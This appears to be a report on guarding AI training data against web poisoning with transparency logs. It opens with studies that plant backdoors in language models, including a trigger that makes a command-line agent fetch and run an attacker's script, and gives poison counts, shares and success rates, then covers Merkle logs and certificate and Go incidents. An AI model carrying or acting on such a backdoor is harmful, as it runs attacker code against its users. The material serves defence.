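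In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor that makes a model download and run a script from an attacker's server, which is a more serious harm than producing gibberish. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a filtered corpus derived from Common Crawl. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into a command-line agent, a program that carries out requests by issuing text commands to a computer.

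The poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and the researchers wrote it in two styles. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others explained in ordinary prose, like technical documentation, that the command was the correct response to the trigger. The researchers also compared two triggers, a string of rare characters and a kind of file path that could occur naturally in a user's request.

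Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one response contained the command. With the prose documents and the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, compared with 50.9% when only one response was drawn. The rare-character trigger worked on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 responses. The agents never issued the command on ordinary command-line requests without the trigger, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned agents.

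Poisoned prose worked far better than poisoned sample conversations, which reached only 3.2% with the same trigger and model size. Prose is also harder to filter, because it has no special format to look for. But the researchers added the poison to a corpus that had already been filtered, so they did not test whether such documents would get in from the open web or survive rewriting.

Larger models were also more vulnerable. With the file-path trigger and prose documents, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that company preferences faded more in larger models during fine-tuning. The two studies differ in too many ways to resolve this conflict, but the trigger may partly explain it. A general preference can affect many of the answers that fine-tuning corrects, while a backdoor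 stays inactive as long as the clean examples never contain its trigger. Neither study tested models close to the size of today's leading systems.

Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents. The 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, compared with none when the trigger was absent. But the backdoor barely worked, since the rate in a single try was 0.07%. These results come from one training run, which used the weaker rare-character trigger.

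### Fixed count or share of the corpus

The 2025 result suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters, while the headline result for agents is a percentage. This difference affects what a log needs to catch, because a site of a given size stays just as dangerous as training sets grow if the danger depends on the number of documents, but becomes less dangerous if it depends on their share.

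For simple effects measured before post-training, the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data more than twentyfold without changing the outcome. The company-preference experiment supports the same conclusion, although its designers described the poison as a share. They trained a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001%, so both saw between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. The models' preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points respectively, despite the tenfold difference in share.

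Fine-tuning gives similar results. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in an agent with 4 billion parameters. None worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, four runs that used the same mixture of data and differed only in their random starting point had success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

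The required number depends on the behaviour, however. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five smaller-scale runs covering both triggers, and the finished agents never issued the command. Their documents were also shorter, averaging about 200 tokens against 1,680 in the gibberish experiment, so 250 of them contained only about an eighth as much text.

Three of their runs used 50,000 documents each, with the same trigger and style of poison:

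| Model size (parameters) | Training data (tokens) | Share poisoned | Prompts with a success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

These figures would be similar if the count alone decided the outcome, and the first row would be the highest if the share did. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Each row is one run, and repeated runs at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model with this trigger. The table is therefore too noisy to establish a rule for agents, and it doesn't show that a fixed count is enough.

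A count is still the more useful unit for judging the risk from a website, because an attacker controls a number of pages, whatever share of the corpus they make up. But 250 is the lowest number known to work for one crude behaviour, which doesn't make it a general threshold.

### How small a site could matter

If every page reached the training data, an attacker could plant the gibberish backdoor with a site of 250 pages. If half got through, the site would need 500 pages. Even if only 5.5% got through, the rate for comment pages, it would need about 4,500. That rate is probably too low for an attacker who owns the site.

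None of these amounts to a large website. Common Crawl's recent monthly crawls average roughly 65 pages per registered domain, so it would collect 250 pages from about four average domains. Those 250 pages would be about one in nine million of the pages in the October 2026 crawl, far too few for anyone to notice by sampling pages at random.

The strong agent backdoor needed far more documents. At about 200 tokens each, 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is around half a million documents, or the pages of about 7,700 average domains. One site could in principle publish that many, but the crawler would have to save them, and such sudden growth would be conspicuous. A single medium-sized site could publish enough for the 2,500-document version, but that version almost never worked.

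A repurchased site with a few hundred pages could therefore be enough to matter for a simple backdoor in a pretrained model. There is no good evidence yet that a site of that size could control a finished agent. Ignoring small domains in the log would still be risky, because an attacker could spread 250 pages across ten lapsed club websites, 25 to a site. None of the ten would stand out by size, so someone reading the log would have to notice that they had changed hands around the same time or gone to the same buyer.

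## How a transparency log exposes tampering

Someone looking for ten lapsed club sites that went to the same buyer has to see every log entry exactly as the operator first recorded it. An ordinary database can't guarantee this, because whoever runs it or breaks into it can delete an entry without leaving a trace. Outsiders can detect such a deletion in a transparency log if they have kept just one 32-byte hash.

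### Eight page records in a Merkle tree

Suppose a log has eight entries, each a short record of one visit to one web page. Record 3 contains the hash of the bee club's page as the crawler saved it in March. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains:

```
                      root
               /                \
            A                      B
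         /     \                /     \
       P         Q            R         S
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    h1   h2   h3   h4      h5   h6   h7   h8
    |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
    1    2    3    4       5    6    7    8
```

Here h3 is the hash of record 3, Q is the hash of h3 and h4 joined together, and so on up to the root, which is the hash of A and B. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give the exact rules. With SHA-256 as the hash function, and || meaning "followed by", they are:

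```
hash of a record  =  SHA-256(0x00 || record)
hash of a pair    =  SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

Records and pairs of hashes get different first bytes before hashing, so no one can pass off a pair of hashes as a record. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left side of the tree holds the largest power of two below the total, so seven entries split into four and three.

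### Proving that record 3 is in the log

A laboratory that has record 3 and the root can check that the record is in the log without seeing the other seven. It needs only h4, P and B, which together form the inclusion proof:

1. Hash record 3 to get h3.
2. Hash h3 with h4 to get Q.
3. Hash P with Q to get A.
4. Hash A with B and compare the result with the root.

The laboratory can accept these three hashes from anyone, even an operator it distrusts, because a wrong hash would lead to a wrong root.

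Now suppose someone replaces the March hash in record 3 with the hash of the new owner's page, to hide the fact that the page changed. Four of the tree's fifteen hashes change:

```
before:     h3    Q    A    root
after:      h3'   Q'   A'   root'
unchanged:  h1  h2  h4  h5  h6  h7  h8  P  R  S  B
```

Anyone who kept the old root can see that it no longer matches. To avoid this, the forger would need a different record with the same hash, and nobody knows how to find one for SHA-256. A lazier forger could alter the stored record and leave all the hashes alone. As Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* points out, a reader who skipped the inclusion proof would not notice. (Transparency.dev is a site where TrustFabric, a team at Google, publishes its work on logs.)

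### Proving that the log only grew

The root also changes whenever the operator adds an entry, so a new root alone is not evidence of tampering. A consistency proof shows whether the operator only added entries or also changed earlier ones.

Suppose the log had four entries when the laboratory first looked, and the laboratory kept the root, A. When the log has grown to eight entries, the operator sends the new root and one more hash, B. The laboratory hashes its copy of A with B. If the result is the new root, the first four records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had altered record 3, the new root would be the hash of A' and B, and the operator could not find any hash that gives that root when combined with A.

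This proof is short because four is a power of two. For a log that grew from three entries to eight, the proof is h3, h4, P and B. The laboratory uses P and h3 to rebuild the old root, and all four hashes to rebuild the new one.

The check works only for someone who kept the old root. Otherwise the operator can alter a record, recalculate the whole tree and present the result as the original.

### The size of a proof

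Each doubling of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the longest inclusion proof:

| Entries | Levels | Longest inclusion proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 hashes, 96 bytes |
| 2.16 billion (the October 2026 crawl) | 32 | 32 hashes, 1,024 bytes |
| 26 billion (a year of such crawls) | 35 | 35 hashes, 1,120 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one hash more than the number of levels.

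The tree keeps the proofs small. In *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, Rosenberg describes a simpler log, the hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest entry and the hash before it. To prove that an early entry is in the chain, the operator has to send every later one. With 2.16 billion entries of 32 bytes each, the proof could be 69 gigabytes.

Attaching a one-kilobyte proof to every page of the October crawl would take about 2.2 terabytes. A laboratory that downloads the whole crawl can avoid storing these proofs by hashing all the records itself and comparing the resulting root with the log's, using a few dozen extra hashes to cover entries from other crawls. Individual proofs are more useful to someone who trains on a selection of pages.

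### Checkpoints and split views

Readers also need to know that a root came from the log's operator. The operator therefore publishes checkpoints, signed statements of the log's current size and root. C2SP, a project that writes shared specifications for cryptographic tools, defines the format in *Transparency Log Checkpoints*. For a log of crawled pages, a checkpoint might look like this:

```
example.org/crawl-log
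2160000000
(root hash, 44 characters)

— example.org/crawl-log (signature)
```

The first line of a checkpoint identifies the log, the second gives the number of entries and the third gives the root. The operator must never sign two checkpoints that a consistency proof cannot connect. Anyone who holds two such checkpoints can use the signatures to prove that the operator broke this rule.

A dishonest operator can still try to prevent anyone from comparing those two checkpoints. Suppose the operator is working with the person who poisoned the bee page. The operator gives the laboratory a tree in which record 3 contains the hash of the poisoned page, and gives everyone else a tree with the original hash. The laboratory's download matches the log it was given, and other readers see nothing wrong. Records are only ever appended to each tree, so every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds.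 Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent these split views and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

Readers can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints, which engineers call gossip. *Secure the Public Go Module Ecosystem* (Cox and Valsorda, 2019), which proposed a log of software packages for the Go programming language, explains why a split view is hard to maintain. Once the server has shown a victim the false tree, it must show the victim that tree every time and never show it to anyone else, because a single mistake would give someone evidence of the split. Fetching checkpoints through another organisation's server makes a mistake more likely, because the log's operator will find it harder to recognise the victim.

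### Witnesses

Gossip works only if the right readers happen to compare notes. Newer logs use witnesses, independent parties that countersign a checkpoint after checking that the log only grew. C2SP's *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* sets out the procedure:

1. The operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last one that this witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
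2. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the old size with its own records and verifies the proof. If the size has not changed, the root must not have changed either.
3. If everything is correct, the witness stores the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the current time. Otherwise it refuses to sign.

A witness has to remember only one checkpoint per log and never reads the entries, so it can serve many logs at once.

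A witness's signature means that, at the stated time, the checkpoint gave the root of the largest consistent tree that the witness had seen. Others may have seen a different tree. In a 2022 discussion of this limit on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project that builds logs of signed file hashes, one participant noted that users need signatures from several independent witnesses to be convinced.

The number of signatures readers require determines how many witnesses must cheat before the operator can show different readers conflicting trees. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers accept only checkpoints signed by at least three. Two conflicting checkpoints would need six signatures, so at least one witness would have to sign both, which an honest witness would never do. If readers required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to cheat. If they required only two, the operator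 could show one tree to two witnesses and a different tree to two others, and deceive readers without any witness cheating. In general, with *n* witnesses and a threshold of *k*, a split view needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest witnesses, so *k* should be well over half of *n*.

This calculation assumes that laboratories and monitors choose from the same set of witnesses. If their sets have no members in common, the operator can show each set a completely different tree without anyone noticing, according to another message on Sigsum's list.

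Witnesses also need to be independent of one another. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, called ArmoredWitnesses, held by custodians around the world. But TrustFabric operates the whole network, so all 15 depend on its reputation alone. According to Transparency.dev, in April 2026 the team also had development and staging witnesses on Google's cloud and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists further public witnesses, and Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes another, with a warning that it may well have bugs. Someone building a crawl log could test it with these witnesses, but would need firmer commitments from their operators before laboratories relied on it.

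Even with honest witnesses, an operator can give monitors an old checkpoint while adding a malicious entry to the current tree. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) points out that this attack leaves no proof of misconduct, because the old checkpoint is genuine. Monitors can guard against it by rejecting checkpoints whose witness signatures are too old. This check is easy to forget. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, originally left it out of his example log and later added it in 15 lines of code. C2SP's witness specification still lists getting up-to-date checkpoints to monitors as an open problem.

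### Tiles

Older logs keep the tree in a database and calculate each proof on request. This puts a heavy load on the servers when many readers want the whole log. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues certificates, reports in *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* that readers have overloaded its logs this way. Operators can limit how fast each reader downloads, but that slows down the monitors looking for problems.

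Newer logs publish the tree as tiles, ordinary files that each hold up to 256 hashes. A full tile is 8,192 bytes and covers eight levels of the tree, but it stores only the lowest level because readers can calculate the rest. Each hash in the layer above summarises one full tile, so four layers of tiles cover the 32 levels needed for 2.16 billion entries. The complete set would be about 8.5 million tiles, or 69 gigabytes.

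To check one record, a reader downloads one tile from each layer, plus a few more if the right-hand edge of the tree is incomplete, and assembles the proof from them. This takes at least 30 times as much data as downloading a ready-made proof, but the operator does no calculation. Full tiles never change, so any web server or cache can store and serve copies. Tiles also make split views harder to target. Cox and Valsorda note that a request for a full tile does not reveal which version of the log the reader saw last, information a dishonest server could use to recognise a victim.

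The format is no longer experimental. The major browsers now accept certificate logs that use it, and Let's Encrypt's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025) counts at least three compatible programs besides its own, including one from Google and one from Cloudflare.

### Who does what

A working log needs five parties, and each protects against a different failure.

| Role | Task in a log of web pages | What goes wrong without it |
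|---|---|---|
| Submitter | A crawler's operator sends a record of each saved page | The log has nothing to compare with later copies |
| Log operator | Adds records in order, signs checkpoints and publishes tiles | Readers have no common list |
| Witness | Countersigns checkpoints after checking that the log only grew | The operator can show different trees to different readers |
| Monitor | Reads every entry and looks for suspicious ones | Evidence of an attack sits in the log unread |
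| User | A laboratory refuses to train on pages that are not in the log | An attacker can supply unlogged pages that no monitor will see |

Submitters need confirmation that their records are in the log. Many certificate logs immediately return a signed promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours. Let's Encrypt reports several cases in which a log missed or nearly missed that deadline because it stopped working before adding the entry. Sigsum's *System Transparency Logging* describes a design without such promises, in which the submitter waits for an inclusion proof. This suits a monthly crawl, because a short delay does no harm.

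Monitors have the most work. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that a monitor must download every entry, even to check only a few domains, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search returned all the matching entries. A related structure called a verifiable map can prove this, but someone has to build and maintain it alongside the log.

A monitor must also be able to recognise a bad entry. The owner of a domain can spot a certificate they never requested, and anyone can check that the Go log lists only one hash for each version of a package. Web pages are harder to judge, because most changes are innocent and nobody can later check what the server sent in March. Monitors of a crawl log would therefore have to rely on patterns, such as the bee club's new registrant and changed page.

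The laboratory can automate almost all of its check. The dataset's publisher can supply each record with its inclusion proof and a checkpoint signed by the witnesses, and the laboratory can verify all three offline. The laboratory must also hash the page and compare the result with the record, because the record's proof would remain valid even if someone altered the page after logging.

### What the log guarantees

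If enough witnesses are honest, readers who carry out these checks can be confident that nobody has removed or rewritten an entry since it entered the log, and that everyone sees the same list. Monitors may see the newest entries a little later than other readers, depending on how old a checkpoint they accept. The log makes tampering detectable, but it can't stop an operator from losing files or shutting down. A witness's saved root can expose the loss but can't restore the data.

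The log does not guarantee that an entry is true or that the page it describes is harmless. Transparency.dev notes that "lies can also be recorded in logs." If a crawler saves a poisoned page, the page's record gets the same valid proof as any other. A dishonest submitter could also log the hash of something the server never sent, or leave out a page.

The date in a record is likewise only the submitter's claim, but witness signatures limit backdating. If witnesses signed a checkpoint containing the record on 5 March, the record existed by then. If someone adds a record in June and dates it to March, monitors can see from its position in the log that it arrived after the spring checkpoints, and can flag the discrepancy.

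### Signed lists and blockchains

A signed list of hashes may be enough to protect a finished dataset, provided that users compare their copies of the list. Otherwise the publisher, or a thief with the signing key, can sign a second list and send it to one victim. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations sign independently and accepting whatever a majority approved, but rejected the idea because it cost much more and still gave no way to detect a successful attack. A log also suits growing datasets better, since a short consistency proof can connect each month's version to the last.

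Publishing each root on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, is another way to stop an operator from showing different trees to different readers. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* applies this idea to Sigstore, a public log of software signatures. The operator would need only one blockchain entry per checkpoint, however many pages the log covered. But a published root does not prove that the log only grew, so readers, or a program on the blockchain, still have to check consistency proofs. A blockchain can therefore take over part of the witnesses' job, but it adds transaction fees and reliance on another system, and the log still needs monitors to read its entries.

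## What public logs have caught and missed since 2013

A transparency log is useful only if people submit entries to it, read them and keep the servers running. Certificate Transparency has tested all three conditions for more than a decade. Cloudflare (2025), which runs some of its logs, reports that they had taken in over 17 billion certificates by April 2025. The log of Go software packages is more like a crawl log in that it holds hashes of content that strangers publish.

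### Why certificate authorities submit

A website gets its certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust to check who controls a domain. Any of the roughly 150 authorities can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. They used one to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google noticed because it had fixed in advance which certificates to accept for its own sites, a method that would not scale to the whole web.

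In response, a team at Google designed Certificate Transparency in 2013. Its logs give a domain's owner a chance to see a bad certificate, though they do not stop an authority from issuing one. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed receipt, and the authority puts the receipts in the finished certificate. A browser that finds too few receipts shows an error page instead of the site.

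Certificate authorities submit certificates to the logs because their customers' sites would otherwise stop working. Chrome began requiring logging on 1 January 2015 for Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the organisation's legal identity. It extended the requirement to the other types in April 2018, according to DigiCert (2026), an authority that also runs logs.

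The browsers' check is strict enough to catch honest mistakes. agwa.name's *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work* (2025) identified 16 authorities that had mishandled a routine changeover to new logs, causing some or all major browsers to reject certificates they had issued. None had to publish an incident report, because authorities could still issue unlogged certificates to customers who did not need browsers to accept them. Chrome removed that option in June 2026 by requiring the authorities it trusts to log every public certificate.

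Nothing rejects unlogged training data the way browsers reject unlogged certificates. Common Crawl could choose to log every page it saves, so a crawl log could fill up without enforcement. But pages that laboratories collect with their own crawlers, and images they download from link lists, would probably stay out of it unless someone refused to use unlogged data.

Enforcement would at least be less risky for a crawl than for certificates. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) calls the dependence on logs an "issuance bottleneck", because a certificate authority that cannot get enough receipts cannot issue certificates. A dataset's publisher can usually wait a few days for a log to recover.

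### What the logs have caught

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the authority Symantec, issued a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery four days later. Symantec had created the certificate during an internal test, and it was valid for only one day (Somogyi and Eijdenberg 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec then looked for similar mistakes and found more, including certificates for the browser maker Opera's domain, according to Opera's *Misissued certificates*. Chrome then required authorities to log only Extended Validation certificates, so the google.com certificate might never have reached a log if it had been of another type.

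A more recent case more closely resembles the problem of repurchased domains. In September 2026 attackers compromised the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa) and changed the DNS records of domains under those endings. They then requested certificates for domains belonging to Google and other organisations. The attackers passed the certificate authorities' checks because they controlled the domains at the time.

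Google blocked the certificates for its own domains and then used the logs to find other victims, including several leading global brands, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*. The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates and counted 32 issued between 22 and 27 September. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* adds that most of the certificates in each attack appeared within about 90 minutes. The logs were therefore more useful for measuring the damage than for preventing it. The certificates had no technical faults, so only someone who knew that control of the domain had changed could tell that they were bad.

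A log can also show that something did not happen. In October 2026 *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) disclosed that the authority eMudhra had generated eight of its signing keys incorrectly, and that anyone could have recovered them since April 2025. An attacker with one of those keys could have impersonated any website. But the logs contained no certificates issued with the keys in that period, so nobody could have used the keys against the main browsers. Other software accepts unlogged certificates, so its users had no such assurance.

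The same condition would apply to a crawl log. If investigators found a poisoned page in one laboratory's data but not in the log, other laboratories could rule out having it only if they had refused unlogged pages.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public DNS resolver at 1.1.1.1, which looks up domain names for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Anyone with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated the resolver to software that trusted Fina, if they could also intercept a user's traffic. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's and Chrome's did not.

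Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. Fina revoked five of the twelve within about half an hour, while the other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from nine days to more than three months. All twelve were in public logs, where anyone could have read them.

The timeline in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) shows how long it took for someone to raise the alarm, and how quickly the companies acted afterwards:

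| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the last certificate |
| 1 September 2025, 05:23 | Someone posts about a suspicious certificate on the forum Hacker News |
| 2 September, 04:50 | Cloudflare receives a report through its vulnerability programme but misclassifies it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Cloudflare receives a second report and misclassifies that too |
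| 3 September, 10:59 | A report on a public mailing list reaches the right team |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates it knows of |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina has revoked all the certificates |

The first public report came more than 18 months after the first certificate. The remaining certificates were invalid less than 20 hours after the right team at Cloudflare saw a report.

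Cloudflare did not find the certificates itself, even though it runs logs and a monitor that warns customers about unexpected certificates for their domains. The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review by hand, and it had not built filters good enough to pick out the suspicious ones. It had left monitoring off for some of its own domains because the alerts were so noisy.

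The volume of alerts is the most worrying of these problems for a crawl log. Its monitors would have many more entries to sort, and they would have no reference to check them against, such as Cloudflare's record of the certificates it had requested. The former owner of a lapsed domain also has no reason to keep watching it.

Cloudflare calls the discovery "a lucky one". The certificates became visible only because Fina submitted them to the logs. Most software that connects to DNS resolvers does not check for log receipts, so Fina could have left the certificates out without causing any errors.

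On 3 September Youfu Zhang, who was not connected with Cloudflare, posted details of three certificates that were still valid. In the discussion that followed, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), other readers searched the log entries and found a Fina certificate for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several for private network addresses or malformed names. They found these in less than two days, using search tools that anyone could have used earlier.

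### How the logs themselves have failed

Chrome requires each log to be available at least 99% of the time over any 90 days, keep a single consistent history, and add each certificate by the promised deadline. It runs its own monitor to check this. Engineers take turns handling the problems the monitor finds and aim to respond within 24 hours, according to Acer (2025), in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*.

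In the 2025 talk *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counted 23 log failures since 2016. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue as a trusted log.

| What went wrong | Failures | Fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log never added certificates it had promised to add | 6 | 6 |
| The log added certificates after the deadline | 5 | 0 |
| The log was unavailable for several days | 5 | 3 |
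| The log signed an inconsistent checkpoint | 4 | 4 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 1 |
| The log contained an inconsistent entry | 1 | 1 |
| The log's private key was no longer secret | 1 | 1 |

Consistency proofs and witnesses exist to expose inconsistent checkpoints, but none of these four came from an attempt to deceive readers. One operator reused a log's key for a test log, another botched a recovery, and a third connected a test log to the production system, which damaged two logs. Anyone who finds conflicting checkpoints in a crawl log should stop relying on the log but not assume the operator is dishonest.

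Ayer attributes only one of the 23 failures to a security breach and two to cosmic rays, which can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. The most common causes were design decisions, such as issuing receipts before storing the certificates or keeping data in large databases that were hard to expand or repair. He estimates that simpler designs would have prevented 12 to 18 of the failures.

DigiCert's logs ran into several of these problems at once in March 2025. Certificates were arriving at 2 to 2.5 times the earlier rate, but DigiCert had sized its databases based on the previous year's total. Its Nessie log slowed down at about 880 million entries, and engineers found that some entries were still missing from the tree after several days. On 17 March, Google warned DigiCert about missed deadlines. Alerts about Nessie arrived from 20 March, but nobody acted on them until the 31st. DigiCert's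 review, *DigiCert working to address log issues* (Blevins, 2025), lists too many alerts, gaps in training and unclear responsibility as causes. DigiCert retired Nessie and two other logs because of the failures.

DigiCert also warned that its Yeti log, which had reached 1.25 billion entries, might fail in the same way, since the company had tested the software only up to a billion. Chrome retired Yeti that July after errors that *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* (Ibarra Lopez, 2025) describes as unrecoverable. One monthly Common Crawl release has more pages than either log had entries at those points. Logs of that size are possible, and Ristić notes that many certificate logs now hold over two billion certificates. But anyone building a crawl log should test it at several times the size of a single crawl before relying on it.

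Certificate Transparency can survive the loss of a log because certificate authorities submit each certificate to more than one, but it has never had many operators. Chrome at first required every certificate to appear in at least one log run by Google. Hardenize says Chrome dropped this rule in April 2022. Three years later, Cloudflare counted only six organisations running logs, including itself, and said that losing one or two logs could destabilise the whole system. A crawl log with one operator and no copies would be much more fragile, since losing a single database could destroy the only record of a month's pages.

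### The move to static logs

Static logs, which are built from tiles, avoid many of these failures because they need no large database and add each entry before returning a receipt. Growth in the number of certificates made the switch to static logs urgent. Aas (2025) says in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Each of Let's Encrypt's older logs covered about six months of certificates and took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and running them cost nearly a million dollars a year.

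Chrome began taking applications for static logs on 1 April 2025. It required these logs to publish each entry within a minute, compared with 24 hours for older logs. As a precaution, each certificate still needed a receipt from at least one older log, according to DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. By November, three operators had static logs that Chrome accepted, and the Chrome team proposed dropping this requirement, which would let certificates rely on static logs alone from March 2026 at the earliest. Let's Encrypt stopped adding entries to its older logs in December 2025 and planned to shut them down at the end of February 2026.

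The new design still depends on correct software and on people noticing faults. In July 2025 Cloudflare launched static logs called Raio, and within two days of launch a bug caused one of them to lose tiles. Cloudflare's monitor detected the missing tiles 47 minutes after the bug occurred but sent no alert. Google told the company about the problem a day later and credited Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, with finding it (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). Cloudflare withdrew its applications to the browsers, fixed the bug and replaced the damaged log. The damage was small because no certificates depended on the log yet.

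Changing a log's format can also leave monitors unable to read it. Static logs accept certificates in the same way as older logs, but monitors have to download them differently. DeBlasio warned that monitors without updated software could miss certificates. The search service MerkleMap decided not to support the format, so people who rely on it alone will not see certificates that appear only in static logs. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* calls the format a step backward and disputes Let's Encrypt's cost figures.

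A crawl log would have to accept entries faster than certificate logs do. A crawl of 2.16 billion pages, spread evenly over a month, would produce about 830 records a second. In early 2025, one of Cloudflare's older logs was receiving about 70 submissions a second, and the company put the capacity of its static software at upwards of 500. That would not be enough for a single log of the whole crawl. The operator could split the records among several logs. Accepting records in large batches might also help, because the log would handle far fewer requests.

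Certificate logs offer less guidance on how long to keep entries. Each log normally accepts only certificates that expire within a particular six-month period. Once those certificates have all expired, the operator can shut the log down, because browsers no longer need it. Google stopped hosting copies of old logs in January 2026 and directed readers to the Internet Archive (Boneff, 2026, *An update on Google-hosted Mirrors*). Training data has no expiry date, and a laboratory might want to check a page from a 2019 crawl many years later, so a crawl log would need an archive from the start.

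### How Go fixes the first version it sees

Go programmers build software from modules, packages of source code that other people have published. The first time any programmer requests a version of a public module, Google's module mirror downloads it from its source and keeps a copy. The Go log, called the checksum database, records the SHA-256 hash of that version's code. When someone later downloads that version, Go's tools compute its hash and compare it with the recorded one. If the hashes differ, the build fails.

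This prevents an attacker from giving one user a different file under the same name and version number. Google illustrates the benefit with a December 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit for another language, Python. The attacker uploaded a malicious package to Python's main package index under the name of a component that PyTorch distributed from its own index. Python's installer looked in the main index first, so users got the attacker's package. A checksum database would have shown that this package did not match the version PyTorch had already served.

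Some maintainers of link-list datasets now publish image hashes, which allow the same check, though it also rejects some harmlessly resized or compressed images. The rule would not work for ordinary web pages because they have no version numbers. A hash mismatch, which stops a Go build, would be routine in a crawl log.

Go's checksum database also doesn't protect against a new owner who publishes a malicious new version. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, handed control to a contributor, who released a version that depended on code for stealing cryptocurrency. Users downloaded it 8 million times in two months. If event-stream had been a Go module, the database would have accepted the new version's hash like any other. Go protects against such cases with a different rule, under which a program keeps using the version its developer chose until the developer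 decides to upgrade. A monthly crawl instead takes whatever the current owner has published.

### The malicious BoltDB look-alike

BoltDB is a Go database module that 8,367 other packages depend on. In November 2021 an attacker published a module with a very similar name, containing hidden code that let the attacker control any computer that ran it. Go's module mirror stored a copy when someone first requested the module. The attacker then changed the public source on GitHub so that the same version number pointed to clean code.

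From then on, programmers who inspected the source on GitHub saw nothing wrong, but those who installed the module with Go's standard tools received the malicious copy from the mirror. The tools checked that copy against the checksum database, and it matched, as it should have. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reported the attack in February 2025, more than three years after it began. Boychenko works for Socket, a security company whose scanner examined the copy that users received rather than the one on GitHub.

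All along, anyone who hashed the code on GitHub would have found that it did not match the hash in the database. But because the database treats the first version as correct, the clean code would have looked like the wrong one. Someone had to read both versions to learn which was dangerous.

Boychenko still considers it a net benefit that nobody can replace a version once it is in the database. Without that rule, someone who took over an honest module could change versions that people already used. The rule also preserved the evidence, since Socket could examine the 2021 code long after the attacker had removed it from GitHub. But because the record is permanent, users need a separate warning about malicious versions. When Boychenko published his report, the mirror was still distributing the malicious module, and Socket had asked Google to remove it. Even if Google did, the module's hash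 would stay in the log.

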